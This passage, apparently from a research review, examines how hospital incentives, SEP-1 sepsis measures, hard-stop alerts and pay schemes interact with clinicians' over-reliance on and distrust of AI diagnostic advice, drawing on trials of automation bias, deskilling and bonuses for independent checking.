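Comparing whole hospitals before and after SEP-1 avoids much of this, since the mix of patients changes little from one year to the next. Rhee and colleagues did this for 117,510 patients at 114 hospitals. The share who died or were discharged to hospice was 20.3% before and 20.4% after, and the trend did not change. A similar analysis of 11 hospitals also found no effect on mortality. The one before-and-after study with a favourable result did not account for the existing trend in deaths, and its hospital had started a separate sepsis improvement programme at the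 same time.

After SEP-1 began, hospitals completed the bundle more often. They ordered more lactate tests, which help to show how severe sepsis is, and gave more broad-spectrum antibiotics. One study also found more admissions to intensive care. In 2020 the Infectious Diseases Society of America asked for changes to the measure because of overdiagnosis and the overuse of antibiotics. In 2023 the society and five other professional organisations recommended replacing SEP-1 with measures of patients' outcomes.

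New York State has its own sepsis bundle, with somewhat different deadlines. SEP-1 requires a large dose of fluid within three hours for patients with very low blood pressure or high lactate, but New York allows six. In one study of the state's patients, mortality rose with each hour that staff took to complete the bundle. That supports prompt treatment, but the study included only patients who received the whole bundle within 12 hours, so it cannot show whether patients did better with the bundle than without it, or whether the state's rules saved lives.

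### Alerts that are hard to refuse

The bonus schemes and SEP-1 reward hospitals after the event, whereas an alert can make the unwanted choice harder while the clinician is deciding. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the best trial of this method, in which Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues tested a type of alert called a near-hard stop at two hospitals in Philadelphia. The trial ended early.

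The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already telephoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some prescribed them anyway. The new software blocked the second order and displayed a message describing the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians could get round the block by telephoning the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They entered that reason only seven times.

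The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to the new alert or to the usual telephone calls, starting in August 2006. The hospital's ethics board had at first doubted whether it was right to deny the control group the alert, because the alert seemed certain to work. The board approved the trial on condition that the researchers checked for harm every month.

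The software blocked 194 orders. In 57% of these cases the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, which was the response the researchers wanted. The figure was 13.5% in the control group, where the software recorded 148 occasions when it would have blocked an order. Strom and Schinnar describe clinicians with the alert as 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds. Clinicians reordered in 43% of cases with the alert and 86.5% without it, a reduction of about half, which is still a very large effect for a pop-up message. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily.

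In the alert group, alerts had involved 52 patients, and the monthly checks found that treatment had gone wrong for four of them. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two had their warfarin delayed, one by a day and the other by three. The alert's wording included no exception for patients who urgently needed warfarin. The researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the ethics board stopped the trial. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, maintains that nobody was harmed.

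We do not know whether it was right to stop. The trial did not establish how many patients the alert had saved from bleeding, so we cannot weigh that benefit against the delays. The trial's main measure was also whether clinicians agreed with the advice, and on that measure alone the hospital would have kept the alert. It counted a clinician as a success if she dropped a drug that her patient needed, and as a failure if she correctly insisted on both drugs within ten minutes.

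Automation complacency may have played no part in these delays. A clinician can know that an alert is wrong for her patient and still put off the telephone call, or give up because it takes too long. The trial shows that a small obstacle can change clinicians' behaviour as much as a financial penalty might. A hospital that requires a physician's approval before a nurse may override an AI alert creates a similar obstacle, and should expect some nurses to accept alerts they would otherwise reject.

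More trials like this one would help, but research on alerts is generally weak. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review from October 2025, covers 13 randomised trials and 56 before-and-after studies. Only two of the trials kept recruiters from knowing which group the next participant would join, and only 12 of the before-and-after studies allowed for seasonal changes.

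The Philadelphia trial treated the response to an alert as one clinician's choice, but sepsis alerts often involve both a nurse, who sees the alert, and a physician, who orders the treatment. *It Takes Two to Make It Right* (Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer, 2025), a study conducted in collaboration with University Hospitals in Cleveland, examined how nurses' responses to sepsis alerts affect physicians' compliance with the required process. This matters for incentives because a bonus may go to the wrong person. If nurses pass on 60% of alerts, and physicians complete the required steps for 80% of the patients they hear about, the hospital completes the steps for 48% of flagged patients. A bonus that raised the physicians' figure to 90% would increase the total only to 54%, while one that raised the nurses' figure to 90% would increase it to 72%.

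These numbers are invented and assume that a nurse must pass on each alert. SEPTIC, a randomised trial whose registration Syfrah reproduces, should provide real numbers. It tests alerts to nurses and to prescribers, separately and together, and measures whether staff complete the sepsis bundle.

### Why adherence can rise without helping patients

Two theories from economics and psychology predict that incentives will achieve less than hoped. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the better-known one, the multitask model, in 1991. It assumes that a job has several tasks and that the employer can measure only some of them. If the employer pays for those, the worker shifts effort to them from the others.

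In a simplified version, a clinician puts effort *x* into work that the hospital can count, such as signing notes on time, and effort *y* into work that it can't, such as reading them carefully. She cares about both to a degree *m* and receives a bonus *b* for each unit of *x*. Effort tires her, and each kind of work makes the other harder to a degree *g*, between 0 and 1. She chooses *x* and *y* to maximise

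*bx* + *m*(*x* + *y*) − ½(*x*² + *y*²) − *gxy*

As long as she still does some of both, the solution is

*x* = *m*/(1 + *g*) + *b*/(1 − *g*²)

*y* = *m*/(1 + *g*) − *gb*/(1 − *g*²)

The bonus therefore increases counted work and reduces uncounted work, unless *g* is zero and the two do not compete. If a unit of counted work is worth *V* to patients and a unit of uncounted work is worth *W*, the bonus helps patients only if *V* is greater than *gW*. For example, if *g* is one half and careful reading is worth three times as much as prompt signing, paying for prompt signing makes patients worse off. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage when important work is impossible to measure.

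The other theory is that payment displaces professional motivation. A doctor who reads every note because good doctors do so may start to see reading as optional once the hospital pays her for it. In the model, *m* falls as *b* rises, so even uncounted work that does not compete for her time gets worse. When the bonus ends, the multitask model predicts that she returns to her old habits. Under the displacement theory, if her motivation does not return, she does less of the counted work than before the bonus began.

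The Premier results fit the multitask model only loosely. Measured care improved, but deaths fell only as fast as in other hospitals. This is what one would expect if staff had neglected something else that mattered. However, survival was among the measures, so hospitals had some reason to attend to it, although outcomes did not always affect the ranking much. For hip and knee replacements, hospitals hardly differed on the outcome measures, so three measures of antibiotic use largely decided the scores. More importantly, confirming the theory would require evidence that unmeasured care got worse, and a similar fall in deaths does not show that.

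A simpler explanation for both Premier and SEP-1 is that the rewarded steps did little for survival in the first place. In the model, *V* is then close to zero, so the bonus achieves almost nothing even if it distracts nobody. The Incidental Economist's *Pay for performance fail* makes this argument about Premier, suggesting that the measures were chosen because they were easy to track. This explanation also fits SEP-1 better than neglect does, because doctors' main complaint about that measure is that hospitals now give too many antibiotics.

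These programmes provide little evidence that payment displaces clinicians' professional motivation. Adherence rose under the bonuses, so any loss of professional pride was too small to cancel the effect of the money. Irshad and colleagues suggest that the bonuses may have made no difference because doctors were already doing their best for their patients. However, the Premier and SEP-1 studies cannot rule displacement out, because none of them followed hospitals after an incentive ended. A hospital could test the theory by ending payment for a step while still recording how often clinicians complete it.

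Defenders of pay for performance can fairly reply that mortality is too demanding a test. Suppose a treatment lowers the risk of death from 12% to 10.8%, and a bonus raises the share of patients who receive it by 4 percentage points. Overall mortality falls by about 0.05 points, or one fewer death for every 2,100 patients. That reduction would be worthwhile, but few studies could detect it. If randomised trials have shown that a treatment works, a hospital doesn't need to prove it again each time it gets staff to use the treatment more often.

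This is a good defence of rewarding proven treatments. It applies less well to SEP-1, since no trial has tested the whole bundle, and it hardly applies to most AI procedures. An antibiotic works even if the doctor gave it to earn a bonus, but a signature on an AI-written note protects the patient only if someone has read the note. Hand hygiene falls in between. A sensor on a soap dispenser can count how often a nurse uses it, and although she may wash badly, using the dispenser is fairly close to the act that prevents infection, whereas signing a note is much further from the act that catches a wrong dose.

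Premier and SEP-1 also paid hospitals rather than individual clinicians. A physician may never notice that her hospital has gained or lost 1% of its Medicare income, whereas productivity pay changes her own salary. A bonus paid directly to clinicians for following AI procedures could therefore have a much stronger effect than Premier did, both on the steps it rewards and on careful reading, which it does not reward.

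## How often do clinicians follow wrong AI advice?

In most experiments that have tested it, wrong AI advice makes clinicians less accurate, even though nobody pays or orders them to agree with it. The effect varies greatly with the clinician's experience and how easily they can check the advice. The same tools help when they are right, and in large trials of cancer screening the help has outweighed the harm. Clinicians also reject a lot of correct advice.

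### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

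Assessors who did not know which advice a physician had received scored the answers. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

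These averages cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases where they appeared, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower than the control group's. The control group had good advice, so this gap combines the harm from the errors with the help that the other physicians missed. Separating the two would have required a group without AI. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that the trial also had no untrained group. We therefore know that 20 hours of training did not prevent the problem, but not whether it reduced it.

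A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again planted errors in three of six cases, this time with ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 trained physicians. Some of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9) than those who saw only the recommendations. Physicians can evidently catch more errors when they are shown which recommendations to check. The ratings would help less with an error that all the models make.

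Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested clinicians both with and without AI in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They gave 259 clinicians in nine US states descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient can have more than one cause at once, and each needs a different drug. Each clinician treated three patients unaided, then six with software that rated the likelihood of each cause. For three of those six, at least one rating was potentially harmful, nearly always because it was wrong.

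These ratings lowered the share of correct treatment decisions from 62% without AI to 50% with it. A second group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the harmful ratings. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then failed to treat more of the patients who needed treatment, perhaps because they took the missing rating as a sign that nothing was wrong. Choosing which ratings to hide would also be harder in real software, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose them.

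Jabbour's group reported in 2023 that biased models can lead clinicians to wrong diagnoses. Their experiment also tested explanations of the AI's advice as a safeguard. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that such explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. According to Sánchez, one reason is that many explanations are approximations that a second program computes afterwards, so they can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

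Doctors make some of the same mistakes as an AI system without seeing its advice, so agreement with a wrong answer is not always over-reliance. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) accounted for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses, which were hidden from the physician in a randomly chosen set of consultations. When the assistant was wrong, physicians reached the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations where they could see its suggestions and 38.8% where they could not. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of over-reliance than the 55.8% figure, but with so few cases it could be due to chance (*P* = .09).

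The assistant made these errors itself, but it helped overall. Physicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The study has links to the company that makes the assistant, and the unaided physicians could not look anything up, which they could do in a real clinic. Both are reasons to expect a smaller benefit in practice.

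### How much experience protects

Two studies of breast imaging compared readers at different stages of their careers. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Half of the estimates that residents saw were deliberately wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The supposed AI was right about the first ten, to establish its credibility, and wrong about 12 of the remaining 40. The table shows the share of cases in which each group of residents recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy, and each group of radiologists chose the right standard category of suspicion.

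| Study | Readers | With right advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| | Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong advice hardly affected advanced residents in one study, while very experienced radiologists lost almost half their accuracy in the other. Differences between the tasks may explain this. The residents could compare the AI's number with a written description of the findings, and the wrong numbers were at least 33 percentage points away from the right ones. Advanced residents rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at 1 out of 5. Dratsch's radiologists had to judge an image, where the right category is often debatable, after ten cases in which the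 AI had always been right. Experience probably protects clinicians much more when it lets them recognize wrong advice than when they are unsure of the answer themselves.

The first study is also small, with ten residents in each group. Its worst result was among early-stage residents, who recommended the right next step in 48% of cases when the AI gave a cancer a low risk estimate, compared with 92% when the AI's estimate was right.

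In both studies the AI gave wrong advice, which leads to errors of commission. Errors of omission are closer to complacency in the everyday sense, and an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes measured them. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The study was small, and the researchers included many AI errors in the test. But it compared the readers with their own unaided work, so the drop doesn't include the loss of help that correct AI advice would have given.

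A 2012 systematic review by Goddard and colleagues gave much lower figures, reporting that clinicians abandoned a correct judgement for wrong computer advice in 6% to 11% of cases. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used the same measure and found 7%. In that study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. On average, the AI made the experts' estimates more accurate.

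The figures are low largely because the measure divides by all cases, including those where the AI was right. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 cases out of 100. A pathologist would have been right in 14 of those 20 but accepts the AI's wrong answer in 7 of the 14. Her rate is 7%, although she gave up half of the correct judgements that the AI contradicted. The rate depends as much on how often the AI is wrong as on how readily she believes it. Goddard's review also drew mainly on yes-or-no decisions in tasks without images. Later studies have added scans, numerical estimates and language models, and their results suggest that no single rate applies to all of these.

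For numerical estimates, researchers can measure how far a clinician moves towards the advice. If *I* is her initial estimate, *A* the AI's and *F* her final one, the weight of advice is

(*F* − *I*)/(*A* − *I*)

A pathologist who starts at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own. An earlier study they cite found that family doctors assessing cancer risk gave AI advice an average weight of 0.54. Moving halfway towards the AI's estimate is sensible if the advice is independent and about as good as the clinician's own judgement, so it is not in itself a bias. Clinicians go wrong when they move as far towards bad advice as towards good advice.

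Time pressure made the pathologists rely more on the AI. They did not abandon correct judgements more often, but when they did, their final answers were further from the correct one. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. If the effect of time pressure carries over to other specialties, productivity pay that shortens the time per case could make errors larger even if it doesn't make them more frequent.

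Wrong advice can also mislead physicians when they think it comes from a person. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

### Right advice that clinicians reject

Clinicians who rely too little on a good tool can lose most of its benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult cases using their usual reference sources, either with or without GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

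The physicians would have done much better if they had copied the model's answers. They may have dismissed its suggestions because these contradicted their first impression, or asked it poor questions and never seen its best answers. The trial did not record which. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports two possible reasons why physicians with AI do worse than AI alone: they distrust algorithms, and they lose skill as they rely on them. In roughly 75% of studies on such distrust, people overrode algorithmic advice even after learning that it was more accurate, and the tendency was strongest among highly trained experts.

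Some radiologists say they distrust AI. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists who used software to detect bleeding in the skull, half said they trusted it when it agreed with them, but only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Radiologists who believe a tool only when it agrees with them can't use it to correct many of their mistakes. But they had reason to be suspicious, since only 18.5% thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable.

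The same group of physicians can rely too much on some AI outputs and too little on others. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) asked physicians to rank AI outputs by how much they would rely on them. With one type of model, they gave the top rank to 67 wrong outputs and withheld it from 37 right ones. With a second type, they gave it to 49 wrong outputs and withheld it from 5 right ones, so unjustified distrust fell far more than unjustified trust. However, the physicians were only saying what they would do, and they might act differently with a patient.

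Whether clinicians are right to disagree depends on the tool and on who is using it. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on X-rays of children with brittle bones. In 86 instances most of the radiologists contradicted the software, and they were right in 76. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, found that the AI was right in about 55% of its disagreements with consultants and 67% of those with junior residents. A policy that discouraged disagreement would have done harm with the fracture software, but in the Singapore study it would have helped the juniors a good deal and the consultants slightly.

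High override rates for alerts may also reflect poor alerts rather than stubborn staff. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model alert system before anyone outside the company tested it. Sánchez recounts that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, only 12% of its alerts were correct. A nurse who dismissed every alert would have been right 88% of the time. The model also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, so a nurse who took the absence of an alert as reassurance would have been more likely to harm a patient than one who ignored the model.

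### Trials in which AI helped overall

The best evidence of benefit from AI comes from cancer screening. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

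MASAI also provides evidence on over-reliance because it counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. If radiologists had often missed a tumour because the software did, more of these cancers should have appeared in the AI group. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, and the trial found that AI-supported reading was no worse on this measure. Some radiologists probably missed cancers through over-reliance, but the AI helped them find at least as many others. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers detected with AI would never have caused harm.

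In a randomised trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients when software highlighted suspicious tissue, compared with 40.4% without it. Sánchez hypothesises that screening may suit AI because the doctor can check a highlighted spot by looking at it, whereas checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this hypothesis.

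In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians but not that of specialists, and biased answers removed much of the improvement. The quality of the advice thus seems to matter most for the least experienced clinicians.

One can work out how often a tool may be wrong before it does more harm than good. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured how accurately people read X-rays before and after they saw an AI's opinion. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the average change is

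13.4(1 − *e*) − 4.8*e*

This is positive as long as the AI is wrong in fewer than 74% of cases. For the students in the study, who lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, the limit is about 58%. Useful tools are wrong far less often than that. But accuracy counts all errors equally, so a tool that prevented ten unnecessary follow-up scans and caused one missed cancer would pass this test even though it would not be worth having.

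### From planted errors to harm in practice

Experiments that plant errors exaggerate how often patients would come to harm, mainly because they contain so many errors. In Qazi's trial, half the advice given to the flawed-advice group was wrong. If wrong advice lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points, as Jabbour and colleagues found, a tool that is wrong half the time causes 6 extra errors per 100 decisions, while one that is wrong 2% of the time causes about 0.24. Researchers plant errors because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to see how clinicians respond to wrong advice.

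The participants also have no patient to examine and no colleague to ask, and a real hospital might catch the error later, when a test result comes back. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures of trust and reliance often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians.

Other differences, however, may make clinicians more likely to accept any given error on the ward than in the laboratory. People check less as errors become rarer, and an experiment in which half the advice is wrong can easily make them suspicious. Participants also know that someone will mark their answers. In practice, correcting an error takes time from other work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Even if a clinician's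 loss of accuracy doubled from 12 points to 24, the tool that is wrong 2% of the time would still cause fewer than one extra error per 200 decisions.

Studies that use a model's own mistakes avoid the artificial error rate. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight French pathologists read 115 biopsies of the larynx twice, once with a grading model and once without. With the model, they recognised 88.8% of invasive cancers, missing 35 in 312 readings of slides that contained cancer. Without it, they recognised 82.7%, missing about 54 in the same number of readings.

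The model had also missed the cancer in 19 of those 35 readings. In five of the 19, the pathologist had found the cancer when reading the slide unaided. These five, about 1.6% of the readings, are the likely cases of over-reliance, but some may be due to chance because pathologists don't always give the same answer twice. The model had marked its confidence as low on every cancer that it and a pathologist both missed. The less experienced pathologists followed it anyway, sometimes diagnosing the cancer as harmless tissue.

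Even fewer studies have counted what happened to real patients. One is the study of electrocardiograms that *Black Box Warning* cites. When the computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, clinicians accepted the reading in about a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. The study predates today's AI tools by many years, and hospitals would need similar counts for AI scribes and language models to know how often clinicians accept their errors.

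### Skill when the AI is switched off

Clinicians who rely on AI for long enough may become worse at working without it. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, distinguish deskilling, in which a clinician loses an ability, from upskilling inhibition, in which a trainee never acquires it because the software handles the difficult cases. They found plenty of concern about both but a lack of systematic evidence. The 22 articles in their systematic review were mostly interview studies, reviews and opinion pieces.

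The first direct measurement came in 2025, when Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced detection software. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for other factors.

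The study was observational, so other changes could have caused the fall in detection. It did not randomly assign patients to examinations with or without AI, and those examined without it may have been at lower risk after the software arrived than before. Detection may also vary with the season or have been declining already, and the study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced the software. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may instead have searched less carefully because they had grown used to a prompt. Such complacency, persisting even when the AI is off, might be easier to reverse than a loss of ability, for instance through regular practice without AI.

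Even if the software caused the whole fall, a hospital might still find more adenomas by using it. Suppose the detection rate rises by 14.4 points when the software is on, as in the trial of 685 patients, and falls by 6 points when it is off. The hospital's overall detection rate would then rise if it used the software in more than about 29% of colonoscopies. This threshold is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different patients and doctors. Patients examined without the software would still be worse off.

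## Does paying for accuracy, or holding people accountable, reduce over-reliance?

In most experiments that paid people for correct answers, or for working them out independently, participants relied on AI less but still followed some wrong advice. Asking people to answer for their decisions seems to reduce over-reliance if they take the demand seriously. Nearly all the participants were students or members of the public working for small sums. No published experiment seems to have varied practising clinicians' pay or accountability and then measured how often they followed wrong AI advice.

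### When is a check worth the effort?

A simple model with invented numbers helps illustrate which of these results might apply in a hospital.

An AI tool's output is wrong with probability *e*. Checking it takes the clinician time and effort worth *c* to her, and catches an error, if there is one, with probability *d*. A missed error harms her by *L*, which includes her distress at harming a patient and any penalty. She corrects every error she catches, and checking never leads her to overrule a correct output.

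If she doesn't check, her expected loss is *eL*. If she does, she pays *c* and still misses a share 1 − *d* of the errors, so she expects to lose *c* + *e*(1 − *d*)*L*. Checking is worth her while when the second figure is smaller, which means

*edL* > *c*

Now suppose the hospital pays her a bonus *b* whenever her final decision agrees with the AI. Without checking she always collects it, and her expected return is *b* − *eL*. If she checks, she gives up the bonus each time she corrects an error, which happens with probability *ed*. Her expected return is then (1 − *ed*)*b* − *e*(1 − *d*)*L* − *c*, and checking pays only if

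*ed*(*L* − *b*) > *c*

A reward *a* for every correct final decision has the opposite effect. If she misses an error, she now loses the reward as well as *L*, so the condition becomes *ed*(*L* + *a*) > *c*. The table shows four cases with *d* = 0.6, *L* = 100 and *c* = 2.

| Situation | Error rate | Expected benefit of a check | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 5% | 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 | Yes |
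| Bonus of 40 for agreement | 5% | 0.05 × 0.6 × 60 = 1.8 | No |
| No reward, more reliable tool | 2% | 0.02 × 0.6 × 100 = 1.2 | No |
| Reward of 80 for correct decisions, more reliable tool | 2% | 0.02 × 0.6 × 180 = 2.16 | Yes |

With the 5% error rate, any agreement bonus above about 33 stops her from checking. A bonus larger than *L* would be even worse, because she would gain by following advice she knew was wrong. Productivity pay discourages checking by raising *c*.

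Clinicians act on how often they believe the tool is wrong, which may differ from its true error rate. Rewarding accuracy does little to make a clinician check the tool if she is convinced it is always right, because she expects to find no errors.

If *L* matches the harm to the patient, a clinician who stops checking a tool with a 2% error rate is using her time well. But if a missed error harms the patient much more than it harms her, she may stop checking when she should continue. If the harm to the patient is 300, a check is worth 0.02 × 0.6 × 300 = 3.6, which is more than the 2 she gives up to do it, but she still has no personal incentive to check.

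The assumption that checks do no harm is optimistic. Suppose checking also leads the clinician to overrule one correct output in 50, and that she loses as much from this as from a missed error. With the 5% error rate, the average loss from wrong overrides is 0.95 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.9 per case, which reduces the benefit of a check from 3 to 1.1. A clinician who often overrules correct outputs may do better to check less, or to check only the outputs that look doubtful.

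### Paying for correct answers

If people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, larger rewards for accuracy should reduce over-reliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 114 people who had to find the right exit from difficult mazes. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was sometimes wrong. Each participant earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other, in random order. They followed wrong suggestions less often when they could earn 50 cents.

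Half of the participants also saw the AI's reasoning highlighted on the maze, which made mistakes easier to spot. The highlighting reduced over-reliance more than multiplying the bonus by fifty did. On the scale of the statistical analysis, the highlighting reduced over-reliance by 2.47 (95% credible interval 1.72 to 3.36) and the larger bonus reduced it by 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46). In another of the group's experiments, the display marked in blue where the AI's route went through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion.

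Because everyone experienced both rates of pay, some of the difference may come from people who stopped trying when a maze was worth only a cent. A hospital that introduces a bonus wants staff to check more than they do now, which is different from checking more than they would if offered a discouragingly small payment.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, examined a related choice. In their model, a person can either accept the AI's answer or solve the problem independently, which takes effort *λ*. A correct answer earns *γ* and a wrong one costs *β*. If the AI is right with probability *P*<sub>AI</sub> and the person with probability *P*<sub>H</sub>, accepting is the better choice for her when

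*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*)

Suppose a person would be right 85% of the time if she made the effort to work out the answer herself. A right answer is worth 10 points more to her than a wrong one, and avoiding the effort is worth 1 point. She does best to accept the advice of any AI that is right at least 75% of the time, even though she is more accurate than some of these systems. If a right answer is worth 100 points more, the threshold rises to 84%. So a well-informed, perfectly rational person may still over-rely on AI.

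Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for people who solve a problem independently and get it right. A bonus of *λ*/*P*<sub>H</sub>, about 1.18 in this example, exactly compensates for the effort. They tested the idea with 180 American adults, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs with an AI's help. All participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Each could earn at most £1.80, under one of three schemes:

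| Pay scheme | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on images where people usually beat the AI | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6p for any correct answer | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% | 25.4 |
| 3p, plus 3p if the person chose to solve it | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% | 26.9 |
| 3p, plus 6p if the person chose to solve it and the AI had low confidence | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% | 23.6 |

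All three schemes paid for accuracy, so the experiment tests the effect of adding a bonus for independent work. Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer without trying the task themselves. But the uniform bonus didn't make them more accurate, partly because they could click "solve", enter the answer the AI had just given and collect the extra 3p if it was right. Under the uniform bonus, 45% of responses fitted this pattern, compared with 17% when there was no bonus.

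Some of these people may have reached the AI's answer honestly, since two correct answers will always match. Others admitted to the trick in their comments. A hospital that paid for "independent review" would face the same problem as one that pays for signatures.

The bonus aimed at low-confidence answers looks better, but the evidence that it improved accuracy is weaker than the published significance tests suggest. Holstein and colleagues report *p* < 0.001 for the overall gain, after weighting participants by how precisely their accuracy could be estimated. But the gain is only 0.09 standard deviations, and by the usual calculation, a difference that small between two groups of 60 could easily be due to chance. The larger gain of 0.25 standard deviations, on images where people usually beat the AI, is also uncertain, but the fall in reliance is far too large to be due to chance.

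People on the targeted bonus also worked more slowly and reported a heavier mental load. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives roughly 15.4 correct answers in five minutes, compared with 16.3 for people without a bonus. If each image were a patient, the clinic would treat each patient slightly better but see about two fewer in that time. Whether the gain in accuracy justifies seeing fewer patients depends on how serious the errors are.

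The targeted bonus also works only if the AI's stated confidence reliably indicates when it is wrong. In the French study of larynx biopsies, the pathology model's confidence was low for every cancer that both it and a pathologist missed, so such a bonus might have helped. It would not help with errors the AI makes with high confidence.

### When money is not enough

Paying for accuracy works less well when people don't realize the advice is wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. Participants could say they didn't know.

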